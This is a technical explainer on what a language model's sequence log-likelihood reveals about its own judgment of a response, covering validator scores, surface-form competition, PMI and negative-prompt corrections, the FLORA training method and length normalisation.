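# What a language model's sequence likelihood reveals about its own judgment of a response

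## How a sequence is scored, and what counts as endorsement

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots write by drawing from those probabilities, one piece at a time. Researchers can also multiply the probabilities of the pieces in a response to get the probability of the whole response, even if the model never wrote it. They often read this probability as the model's opinion of whether the response is right. Whether that reading is sound depends on what determines the probability, and on what it would mean for a model to have an opinion of a response at all.

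### From tokens to a score

The pieces of text, called tokens, may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the vocabulary's size at between tens of thousands and about a hundred thousand. The network computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Every token therefore gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities at any one position add up to one.

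The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x follows from the product rule. Multiply the probability of the first token, given the prompt, by the probability of the second token, given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This sum is the sequence log-likelihood. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a response that scores 1 nat higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Logarithms are used mostly because they are easier to handle than very small probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each. The product is about 0.000014, and its logarithm is about −11.16.

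Suppose the prompt is "Who directed Fight Club?" and the response is "David Fincher", with one token for each name and a special token that marks the end. The calculation below uses invented but plausible probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given all that precedes it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| David | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Fincher | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| end marker | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| whole response | 0.513 | −0.67 |

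"David" has the lowest probability, because the model could have opened in many other ways ("The film", "It was"). Once "David" is there, "Fincher" is nearly certain. The end marker matters because without it the product is 0.57, which is the probability that the response begins with "David Fincher" and then continues in any way.

The per-token average divides this sum by the number of tokens, here −0.67 / 3 = −0.22. Researchers use it because each further token can only lower the sum. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average, here about 1.25. Aboulalaâ interprets it as an effective number of choices, so at a perplexity of 10 the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens. Frequency correction subtracts from the sum the log-probability that the same text has without the question, for instance after an empty prompt. The result is the pointwise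 mutual information (PMI), the amount by which the question raised the answer's log-probability.

A model can score a response it did not write. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. The evaluator joins the prompt and the response into one text, drops the last token because nothing after it needs predicting, and runs the network once. The prediction at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so a single run gives a probability for every possible next token at every position. The evaluator then looks up the probability of each token in the response and adds up the logarithms.

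In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator scores every option and records the one with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. This method treats likelihood as the model's opinion. The evaluator needs the model's unmodified probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces don't provide probabilities at all. Users can also modify them, either by sharpening or flattening the distribution with a setting called temperature or by cutting off its unlikely tail. Keeling and Street argue that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, normally 1, with nothing cut off.

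### Four things the number might track

The sequence log-likelihood measures how likely the model is to produce this exact text after this prompt. People who cite it usually care instead about whether the response is true, whether people would prefer it, or whether the model would judge it good if asked.

High probability means that a sequence is typical, not that it is correct (Aboulalaâ). *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a biased coin that lands heads, say, 60% of the time. If a model is continuing a sentence about a toss, its probability for "heads" reflects how often people write "heads". If the prompt asks for a prediction, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, so an ideal predictor gives it a probability of 1. Only when the prompt asks for the chance of heads should 60% appear, and then in the text of the answer, not in the token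 probabilities. Wagner and Abend also cite earlier work in which models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

A base model has learned only to predict text, and human preferences enter through later training. Developers usually train the model first on examples of instructions with good responses, then often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs using a stand-in for human ratings. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference model, the fixed earlier version from which this stage starts. The resulting post-trained model's likelihoods reflect both what was common in text and what earned reward. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, note that raters may reward an answer for being helpful, concise or elegant as well as truthful, and that even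 when they reward truthfulness, they may be rewarding what they believe to be true.

A model's own verdict on a response can also disagree with the likelihood it assigns, and either one can be right. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, the words "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of". The most likely next token was "fruit", but when they asked the same model whether olives are fruit, it answered No. Olives are fruit, so the likelihood favored the correct answer and the verdict was wrong. In an example from *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, by Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the task was to turn a sentence into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model assigned a higher likelihood to a short email with only a few placeholders than to one that followed the instruction, but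 when judging them, it rejected the short email and approved the compliant one.

### Measuring endorsement

Endorsement here means the verdict a model gives when asked about a response. It is a disposition to answer in a certain way, which researchers measure with a second prompt.

The most common method is to show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The logarithm of their ratio is the validator score. If "Yes" and its spelling variants get 0.81 and "No" and its variants get 0.09, the ratio is 9 and the score is about 2.2. A score of zero means the two are equally likely. The generator score is the sequence log-likelihood of the same answer when the prompt asks the model to produce one. *RankAlign* instead used the log-odds of the answer's first token alone. P(True), which is similar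 to the validator score, is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true or false.

In a pairwise choice, a model compares two responses and picks the one it judges better. This suits essays or advice, where "correct" has no clear meaning, but it shows only which response the model prefers, and the model may judge both to be bad. Careful experimenters also run each pair in both orders, since a model may tend to pick whichever response comes first.

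Keeling and Street doubt that such verdicts show what a model believes. They argue that beliefs concern propositions, whereas output probabilities attach to tokens, and that each attempt to derive beliefs from token probabilities has problems. The probability of "Yes" alone leaves out other affirmations, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those up still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". One can drop these and renormalise over affirmations and denials, but "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes, and nobody knows how to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one degree of confidence. The probabilities also change when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?".

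Hofweber and colleagues are more hopeful. They define a model's strength of belief as the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent plus dissent, which in the example above gives 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9. They deliberately leave out phrases like "I am quite sure", because whether a model's expressions of confidence match its strength of belief is a separate question. But they caution that a base model may have no beliefs for the ratio to measure, because its internal states only have to predict text, though training that rewards truthfulness could change that. They also caution that the measure fails for a model that has learned to lie.

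*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a middle position, dispositionalism, which holds that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A yes/no verdict is one such disposition, so the natural test is whether it fits with the others. Smolin and Wilder ran such a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave each model 16 prompts per case, with 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments). Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, that number explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the remaining responses, but it explained much less for weaker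 models. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of this number, especially in the strongest models.

So in capable models a verdict seems to be more than an accident of one prompt. A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that predictable behaviour falls short of belief. Smolin and Wilder used the models' sampled answers, so their result supports asking a model for its verdict but does not show that the likelihood of a response carries the same information.

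### Comparing scores with verdicts and with the truth

AUROC, one of three statistics that recur in this research, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

Correlation, usually Pearson's, measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relation. It can overstate agreement, because two scores that both separate right answers from wrong ones will correlate even if they agree on little else. In *RankAlign*, the generator and validator scores of Gemma-2-2B correlated at 0.76 overall on questions about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, but at only 0.55 among the correct answers and 0.45 among the incorrect ones.

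A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability should be right. Aboulalaâ stresses that ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration about the next token, and that this doesn't establish whether the resulting statement is true.

### Why likelihood and endorsement might agree, and why they need not

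One reason to expect agreement is that most replies people write to questions are at least sensible, so a model that predicts text well must give sensible replies more probability than nonsense. Hofweber and colleagues add that representing the world accurately probably helps a model predict text, even though base-model training does not reward accuracy for its own sake. Post-training then often rewards truthful answers directly.

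The argument against treating likelihood as endorsement is that the probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt must sum to one, while any number of responses can be good. Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) use the example of a request to name a noble gas, which has seven correct answers even before counting different ways of writing them. A perfect validator gives Yes a probability near 1 for each of the seven. A generator that splits its probability equally among them can give each at most 1/7, a log-likelihood of −1.95. The log-likelihood of the one right answer to a question about a capital city can be close to 0. If a request has a million equally acceptable replies, as a request for a polite email might, the average acceptable reply scores no better than −13.8. No fixed likelihood cut-off could therefore separate the responses a model endorses from the rest.

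The 2026 paper makes this exact with an idealised speaker who is unsure which set of responses is correct but never utters one it takes to be wrong. Let V be the probability the speaker gives to a response being correct. Let S be the share of occasions on which it would choose that response, on average, supposing the response to be correct. The probability of the speaker producing the response is then V × S, and so

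log-likelihood = log V + log S

Only V reflects endorsement. Suppose the speaker gives helium and oganesson each a 98% chance of being correct but, if they were correct, would name helium 40% of the time and oganesson 0.1% of the time. Their log-likelihoods are −0.94 and −6.93, six nats apart, although the speaker endorses them equally. Suppose it also gives hydrogen, a wrong answer, a 5% chance of being correct, and would name it 10% of the time if it were. Hydrogen's log-likelihood is −5.30, so even though the speaker is consistent, its likelihoods rank hydrogen, which it rejects, above oganesson, which it accepts.

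Since S in the formula cannot exceed 1, V is never smaller than the probability of the response. If this speaker would give a response 90% of the time, it must be at least 90% sure that the response is correct. An observer could then treat high likelihood as good evidence of endorsement, but could infer very little from low likelihood. This guarantee does not hold for real language models. Rodriguez and colleagues state that the models are not rational speakers of this kind, and that even the most advanced ones may give a response high probability and then judge it incorrect.

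## How belief is divided among competing correct answers

A language model asked to name the sudden blocking of blood flow to the heart can correctly answer "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction". The two answers have to share the available probability, and most of it will go to the everyday term. Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) use this pair to show that a low likelihood can come from a rare wording as well as from doubt. In the idealised speaker's formula, V × S, doubt lowers V, the belief that the response is correct, and a rare wording lowers S. Estimating V from a likelihood therefore requires an estimate of S, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get it.

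### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is an exact string, and different surface forms of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability even if they differ only in a capital letter. One multiple-choice question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person chooses among these four, but a model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are good answers but not on the list. As a result, "whirlpool bath" may get less probability than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 had to name the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.",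 "Canada" had the higher probability.

The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define the amount of competition as the combined probability of each option's synonyms, excluding the option itself, summed over the options. Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has a full list of synonyms. Biderman and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the Key Problem of evaluating language models. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated.

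The probability outside the listed options sets an upper limit on the effect of competition. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and all other strings together have 0.10. Even if every other string were a synonym of "puddle", adding their probability would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, so competition cannot have changed the model's choice. The same is true whenever the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

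Wiegreffe and colleagues applied this test to six models of the GPT-3 generation on three sets of questions. Labeling the options with letters in the prompt and scoring only the letters raised the total probability on the listed options to nearly 100% for every model. With the options in the prompt and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices. Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the listed options, and two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt that gave those options the least probability. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12. So how likely an option was depended mostly on whether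 the model had seen the allowed answers, and the model's knowledge of the subject showed in the differences between options.

### Subtracting what was likely anyway

Holtzman and colleagues propose correcting for how common each answer is, since "whirlpool bath" is a rare string after almost any prompt. They divide the answer's probability given the question by a baseline, which is its probability without the question. Their baseline estimates varied wildly when nothing came before the answer, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to predict isolated fragments. They therefore put a short, typical lead-in before the answer, such as "because" when the answer is a cause, and call the result domain-conditional PMI.

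The reason to expect this to work is a symmetry in the formula. For a question x and an answer y,

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

The probability of the question, P(x), is the same for every option, so ranking options by PMI means ranking them by how probable each would make the question. The model then always scores the same string, the question, so different wordings of the answer don't compete for probability.

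An example from COPA, a test about causes and effects, shows the difference. The sentence begins "The bar closed because", and GPT-3 gave the option "it was crowded" a higher probability than the correct one, "it was 3 AM". The log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" was about −20, so the first was about 55 times more probable even though the two mean nearly the same. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the sentence and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so". The log-probability was about −12 in both cases, higher than when the crowd was given as the cause. Scoring the original options by PMI also ranked the right answer first, without reversing the sentence.

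On 16 test sets, domain-conditional PMI had the best accuracy, or tied for it, in 62.5% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw likelihood does worse, because all the scoring methods do equally well on the reversed version of COPA, roughly as well as PMI does on the original. But raw likelihood was more accurate on the reversed sentences than on the originals for only four of eight models, and less accurate for three. The largest model scored 85.2% on the originals with raw likelihood, 89.2% with PMI, and 83.6% on the reversed sentences. Holtzman and colleagues think the reversed sentences are less natural. That may well be true, but if so, the experiment does not separate the effect of competition from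 the effect of phrasing.

PMI clearly failed on two of the test sets. The task in HellaSwag is to pick the right continuation of a passage. A model wrote the wrong endings, and many of them are strange even without the passage. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% on it with PMI and 77.2% with the per-token average. In the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the right answer is often a stock phrase, and PMI scored 63.3% against 73.5% for raw likelihood. On both test sets, the right answer tended to be more common text, and PMI removed that information by correcting for how common each answer was.

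Because PMI is symmetric, ranking answers by PMI is the same as ranking them by P(x | y), which leaves out how plausible each answer was before the question was asked. Suppose a common disease affects 10% of patients and causes a certain symptom in 30% of them, while a rare disease affects 0.1% and causes the symptom in 60%. Among patients with the symptom, the common disease is fifty times as frequent, but PMI ranks the rare one first because the symptom is twice as probable in patients who have it. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) uses a PMI-style score to rank diagnoses for a patient's report, so that labels common in text do not outrank labels that fit the patient. But a label may be common in text because the disease is common, and the score penalizes the label in that case too.

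Wiegreffe and colleagues describe a related side effect of PMI. It stops different wordings of an answer from competing, but makes questions compete instead. An answer that fits many questions has a high baseline, so the subtraction lowers its score more than that of an answer that fits only one. In their experiments, PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the options. With the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, it generally reduced accuracy. They recommend PMI for base models that do not see the options and advise against it for instruction-tuned models.

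Researchers still choose the correction task by task. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and the harder part of ARC, and other scores to the remaining tests. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues compare PMI with two alternatives for base models, and note that a PMI score turned back into a "probability" can exceed 1. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which fixed PMI as its main score in advance, three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time, so an opinion inferred from a model's likelihoods may partly reflect the analyst's choice of rule.

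### Asking for a wrong answer

Rodriguez and colleagues use the idealised speaker to derive a different correction. The speaker assigns a probability to each possible list of valid responses, and V is the total probability of the lists that contain a given response. Once the speaker settles on a list, it chooses a response from that list using a policy, which assigns probabilities to both the answer and its wording. S is the probability the policy assigns to the given response, averaged over the lists that contain it and weighted by each list's probability.

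The new element is a second policy, for occasions when someone requests a wrong answer. It never selects a response on the list. Write p_G for the probability of a response when the prompt asks for a right answer, p_G′ for its probability when the prompt asks for a wrong one, and S′ for the average probability that the second policy gives to the response, supposing the response to be wrong. Then

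p_G = V × S

p_G′ = (1 − V) × S′

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

V / (1 − V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r, where r = S′ / S

The left side is the odds that the response is correct. For a language model, these odds correspond to the ratio of "Yes" to "No" when it validates the response. The equation holds as long as V is neither 0 nor 1.

In the heart example, suppose the speaker is 95% sure that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both valid, in which case it would say "myocardial infarction" 5% of the time. It gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that only "stroke" is valid, in which case it would always say "stroke". "Myocardial infarction" then gets a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and "stroke" gets 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. "Stroke" ranks slightly higher, even though the speaker thinks it is only 5% likely to be right and "myocardial infarction"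 is 95% likely to be right.

Now suppose someone asks for a wrong answer. The speaker offers "stroke" 30% of the time when it is wrong, because it is a tempting mistake, and "myocardial infarction" 1% of the time when it is wrong. Multiplying the probability that each answer is wrong by these rates gives 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 for "stroke" and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for "myocardial infarction".

| | myocardial infarction | stroke |
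|---|---|---|
| V, the belief that it is right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p_G | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| p_G′ | 0.0005 | 0.285 |
| p_G / p_G′ | 95 | 0.18 |
| r | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| odds of being right | 19 | 0.053 |

The division restores the correct order of the answers by a wide margin. It also removes most of the difference between the two correct terms. "Heart attack" has a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, nineteen times that of "myocardial infarction". If the speaker would offer "heart attack" 20% of the time when it is wrong, p_G′ is 0.01 and the ratio is about 90, close to the 95 for "myocardial infarction". Both ratios overstate the speaker's odds, which are 19 to 1 for each correct term, and only multiplying by r recovers those odds.

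### What the correction assumes

No experiment on language models could refute the theorem, because for any V strictly between 0 and 1 and any two positive probabilities, some r makes the equation true. In the idealised speaker, r has a meaning, but nobody can observe S or S′ directly. Rodriguez and colleagues make an empirical claim when they set r to 1. They argue that both policies mostly reflect how common a string is, and that a string is about equally common whether it is right or wrong. If so, log p_G − log p_G′ should match the validator score.

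There is reason to doubt that r is usually close to 1. When a question has few right answers and many wrong ones, each right answer can take a large share of the probability, while the wrong ones divide theirs among many more. This pushes r below 1, as in the example, and makes the ratio overstate the odds. If r is the same for all responses to a prompt, their ranking is unaffected, because ignoring r shifts every log score by the same amount and changes neither AUROC nor the correlation. If r varies within a prompt, the ranking can change. Responses with V of 0.95 and 0.90 have odds of 19 and 9, so values of r that differ by slightly more than a factor of two can reverse their order. Comparing corrected scores across different questions is riskier still, because the number of competing right and wrong answers changes.

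Under the speaker model, p_G is at most V and p_G′ is at most 1 − V, so their sum is at most 1, which researchers could check. If a language model would give the same answer more than half the time both when asked for a right answer and when asked for a wrong one, it cannot be a speaker of this kind.

Models have often ignored requests for an incorrect answer. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) replaced instructions such as "Generate the correct answer" with "Generate the incorrect answer" across nine datasets. GPT-3 and OPT models treated the two instructions almost alike. Their scores on the original and reversed prompts averaged about 50%, and larger models did worse on the reversed ones. If a model ignores the word "incorrect", p_G′ is about equal to p_G, so dividing p_G by p_G′ cancels the effect of the model's knowledge along with that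 of the string's frequency.

Newer models comply more often with instructions to answer incorrectly. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, and looked at questions that the models answered correctly under normal instructions. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the right option 71 to 96% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 16 to 25% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.5 to 4% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The wording of the instruction also mattered. On the harder ARC questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 20% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Rodriguez and colleagues, who tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, expect p_G′ to be their least reliable measurement because post-training does little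 to teach models to give wrong answers.

### Correcting the scores of real models

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the raw generator score with two corrected ones. One subtracts log p_G′, from a prompt that requests an incorrect response. The other is PMI, which they treat as a cheap substitute that needs no such prompt. They used three tasks:

- IFEval tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions, for instance about length or format.
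- HumanEval consists of short Python programming problems, and a solution is correct if it passes all the unit tests.
- The hyponymy task asks for members of a category, such as kinds of furniture.

GPT-4o mini wrote the correct and incorrect responses for IFEval, and a dozen different models wrote the programs, so the experiment can include responses that the tested model would rarely produce. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9b-it, except on HumanEval, where they are for the larger Gemma-4-31b-it. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, followed by the correlation with the validator score.

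| Score | IFEval | HumanEval | Hyponymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 57.5 / 0.163 | 65.7 / 0.341 | 66.9 / 0.315 |
| PMI | 81.0 / 0.440 | 72.9 / 0.224 | 77.7 / 0.500 |
| Negative prompt | 64.5 / 0.253 | 71.1 / 0.385 | 81.2 / 0.480 |

On IFEval, raw likelihood was hardly better than guessing at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, and PMI closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score. For the earlier request for an email with ten placeholders, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing, and a correlation of −0.24. PMI raised these to 85.3% and 0.64 without changing the model. Much of the apparent conflict between the model's likelihoods and its verdicts on these emails therefore came from how common the texts were. Length probably contributed too, since some of the incorrect responses with high likelihoods were short and generic, and PMI corrects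 for length along with everything else that makes a text improbable.

Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improve both measures on all three tasks, but their figures contain an exception. On HumanEval, PMI raised the AUROC from 65.7% to 72.9% but lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224. A correction can therefore make likelihood better at predicting whether a response is correct but worse at predicting whether the model endorses it. This can happen because AUROC compares the score with the unit tests and depends only on how the score ranks responses, while the correlation compares it with the model's own validator and also depends on the distances between scores.

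The negative prompt follows the theorem more closely than PMI does, but it was not the better correction overall. It did clearly worse than PMI on IFEval, and its advantage in AUROC on hyponymy was smaller than its standard error of 4 points. Even the highest correlation in the comparison, 0.50, leaves about three quarters of the variance in validator scores unexplained by a linear fit. Competition and frequency account for some of the disagreement between generator and validator, but much of it remains after either correction.

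### Training the two to agree

Rodriguez and colleagues next trained models to close the remaining gap. Their method, FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment), takes pairs of responses to the same prompt whose validator scores differ by a clear margin, and trains the model to give the higher corrected generator score to the response with the higher validator score. Where correctness labels exist, FLORA also trains the model to produce the correct responses and to give the right Yes or No verdicts. It leaves out pairs in which the label contradicts the validator's ranking, so that the two kinds of training do not conflict.

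The table compares the two versions of FLORA with the untrained model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the labelled examples, and *RankAlign*, the earlier method that aligns likelihoods with verdicts without a frequency correction. All the models are tested with a correction. The cells again give AUROC and correlation.

| Task and model | Untrained | Supervised | RankAlign | FLORA, PMI | FLORA, negative prompt |
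|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma 9B | 78.2 / 0.355 | 74.4 / 0.295 | 74.9 / 0.299 | 85.1 / 0.628 | 60.8 / 0.344 |
| IFEval, Qwen 9B | 69.3 / 0.215 | 73.1 / 0.241 | 75.4 / 0.328 | 79.6 / 0.433 | 66.0 / 0.447 |
| HumanEval, Gemma 31B | 72.9 / 0.224 | 84.5 / 0.285 | 86.9 / 0.409 | 92.2 / 0.668 | 94.2 / 0.763 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 9B | 65.7 / 0.304 | 94.1 / 0.563 | 90.2 / 0.695 | 83.2 / 0.589 | 88.9 / 0.685 |
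| Hyponymy, Gemma 9B | 81.2 / 0.480 | 88.1 / 0.640 | 91.6 / 0.752 | 92.5 / 0.738 | 92.3 / 0.722 |
| Hyponymy, Qwen 9B | 73.5 / 0.429 | 82.6 / 0.486 | 88.2 / 0.704 | 87.3 / 0.694 | 88.2 / 0.694 |

The better version of FLORA had or tied for the highest AUROC in five of the six rows. Its advantage in correlation was largest on IFEval with Gemma and on HumanEval with the larger Gemma. On hyponymy, where answers are a word or two long, it did about as well as *RankAlign*. The choice of correction made a great difference on IFEval, where training with the negative-prompt version left Gemma worse at separating correct from incorrect responses than no training did.

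Rodriguez and colleagues also trained on raw likelihoods, applying the correction only at test time, to see what it contributes to training. On HumanEval, the AUROC fell from 94.2% to 87.9% and the correlation from 0.763 to 0.602. On IFEval, the AUROC fell from 85.1% to 78.5%, but the correlation fell only from 0.628 to 0.611. Both changes were small on hyponymy. So on two of the three tasks, most of the gain in agreement came from other parts of the procedure, such as comparing responses within one prompt and using the labels.

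The HumanEval results need particular caution. To create correct but unlikely solutions, Rodriguez and colleagues put the variable names in all the correct programs in capitals. This is a fair way to test whether a correction works despite an unusual style, but a model trained on labelled programs of this kind could learn that capitals mean "correct" without getting better at judging code. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Qwen from 65.7% to 94.1% on problems it had not trained on, as one would expect if the shortcut played a part. IFEval has no such obvious shortcut, but the gains there were measured on only 20 test prompts.

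Worse verdicts do not seem to explain the increased agreement between a model's likelihoods and its verdicts. Validator accuracy rose on IFEval and HumanEval, from 71.4% to as much as 88.3% for the larger Gemma. On hyponymy it fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, which is within the standard errors.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the assumption about r, and offer their results as indirect support. That support is limited because PMI, which does not follow from the theorem, matched or beat the negative prompt on several tasks. Their framework also treats every response as either right or wrong, never partly correct. They measured only how a model ranks a fixed set of responses, many of them improbable, and did not show that FLORA improves the answer a model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step.

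## Response length and the attempts to correct for it

A long answer nearly always has a much lower sequence log-likelihood than a short one, even when it is the better answer. Most researchers who use likelihoods therefore correct for length, usually by dividing the log-likelihood by the length. These corrections help on some tasks, but they can bias the comparison toward long answers or hide the one token that makes an answer wrong.

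### Why longer responses score lower

Each further token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, since the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. A text is therefore always more probable than any extension of it. But a complete response can be more probable than a shorter one, because its probability includes that of the end marker. In the earlier example, "David Fincher" had a probability of 0.513. If the model gave the end marker a 1% chance straight after "David", the complete response "David" would have a probability of 0.006.

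Over longer stretches, a response's log-likelihood falls at a fairly steady rate, largely because the model divides probability among alternative wordings at every token. Most sentences contain points where a writer could continue in several equally good ways, and no amount of knowledge would let the model predict which one comes next. If a text offers the equivalent of two equal choices per token, its log-likelihood falls by 0.69 nats per token, so 20 tokens score about −14 and 200 tokens about −139. The lower score doesn't mean that the model would judge the longer text to be worse, because the longer text is one of about 2²⁰⁰ texts of similar quality, while the shorter text is one of about a million.

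The sum of token log-probabilities and the per-token average can rank two responses differently. Suppose one response has 5 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and another has 20 tokens with an average of −0.2. The sums are −2.5 and −4.0, so the model is about 4.5 times as likely to write the short response. The long response has the higher average because its tokens were easier to predict, but neither measure shows whether a response is correct.

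### The empty translation

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem years before chatbots. A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation. Its developers wanted the most probable one but could not check them all, so they used beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones at each step. A wider beam finds more probable translations, but the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that quality peaks at a beam width of 10 and then falls as the translations become too short.

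In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation, though it is too slow for practical use. It starts from the score of the translation that beam search found, then explores partial translations one branch at a time. Because added tokens can only lower the score, the search abandons a branch as soon as the branch's score falls below that of the best complete translation so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with that of a human translation.

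| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Most probable translation missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best token at a time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the end marker alone. In three other systems, the share was between 25.8% and 47.7%, and the problem affected nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Ordinary beam search worked well only because it often missed the highest-scoring translation.

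An empty translation can be the most probable output even when its probability is tiny. If each token of a 40-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 6 in 10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of stopping immediately makes the empty translation more probable. A system that samples its output at random from these probabilities would still almost never return an empty translation.

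Ruling out very short translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long. When they instead required the same length as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. These tests covered about half of the test set because exact search with length limits is slower. So the most probable translations were good when all the candidates had the right length, and the problem came from comparing candidates of different lengths.

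There are several explanations for why the models gave short outputs too much probability. Stahlberg and Byrne cite one from Murray and Chiang (2018), which is that a model predicting one token at a time has to reserve the right amount of probability for everything that could follow, and this amount is hard to estimate.

### Dividing by length

The usual corrections are simple. In what follows, L is the sequence log-likelihood, and m, c and b are the numbers of tokens, characters and bytes. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and plain English text uses one per character.

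- The per-token average is L / m.
- The per-character and per-byte averages are L / c and L / b.
- A power-law length penalty gives L / m^α, where α is usually between 0 and 1.
- A word reward gives L + r × m, if one counts tokens as words, where r is a fixed bonus.

The power law leaves the sum unchanged at α = 0 and gives the average at α = 1. For the two responses above, with sums of −2.5 and −4.0, the preference switches from the short to the long response at α ≈ 0.34, or at r = 0.1 with a word reward. The theory doesn't determine the right α or r, so developers tune them on examples. Stahlberg and Byrne object that such corrections have no probabilistic justification and that a setting often works for only one beam size.

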